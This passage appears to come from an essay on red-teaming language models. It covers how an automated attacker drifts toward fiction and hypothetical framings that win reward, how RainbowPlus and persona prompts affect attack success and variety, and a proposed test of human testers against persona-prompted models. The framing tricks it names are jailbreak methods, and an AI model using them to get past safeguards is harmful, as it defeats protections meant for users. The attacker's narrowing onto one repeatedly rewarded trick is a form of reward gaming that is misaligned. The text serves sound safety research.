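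The attacker increasingly presented requests as fiction or hypotheticals, which accounted for 14% of successful attacks early in training and 63% near the end. The attacks also grew longer, which affects the measure of variety. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss of variety was smaller, at 28% to 32%.

An attacker can be expected to narrow its range of attacks when a repeated success earns the same reward as a new one. Suppose one trick works 80% of the time and four others work 20% of the time. An attacker that spends 100 attempts on the best trick gets 80 successes and exposes one weakness. An attacker that divides the attempts equally among the five tricks gets only 32 successes but will almost certainly expose all five weaknesses.

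The experiment is limited because all three training runs used the same 26 goals, Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, and it had no attacker with a different reward for comparison. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, by as much as 66%, so a developer who checked only early would have seen no problem.

RainbowPlus works through a fixed set of harms and styles to keep its prompts varied. When Deng and colleagues removed this structure and relied only on generated personas of ordinary users, the success rate on one large model rose to 21%, one of the highest in the study and about double the 10% that RainbowPlus achieved without personas. But the prompts became nearly identical, with the variety score falling from 0.62 to 0.10.

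### A fair test of people and personas

None of these studies compared the failures that people and personas found in the same system. Deng and colleagues state that their method isn't designed to reproduce what real testers with the personas' backgrounds would do. Researchers could make this comparison by recruiting, for example, Ghanaian students and giving a language model Ghanaian student personas. They would also need to run the same model with no persona and with random personal details, to see whether the Ghanaian identity made a difference. The students and the model would all attack the same version of the system, with the same brief and no list of starting requests.

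An equal budget for people and models is harder to define. If people earn $20 an hour and write ten prompts an hour, $1,000 buys 500 prompts. The same money might buy tens of thousands from a model, far more than any panel could read, so the budget has to include the cost of judging. One solution is to run two comparisons. In the first, the panel judges 500 prompts from each group, chosen at random if there are more, which would show whose prompts are better. In the second, each group's $1,000 can be divided between writing and judging in any way, which would show which method finds more problems for the money.

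Human judges, some of them Ghanaian, should assess the replies without knowing who or what wrote each prompt. A model that misses a local taboo when writing prompts will probably also miss it when judging replies. The judges would sort the failures by kind and record which groups found each kind. If the personas found nearly everything the students did, an organisation could save its recruiting budget for other communities. If the students found kinds of failure that the personas missed entirely, writing more personas would be unlikely to uncover them.
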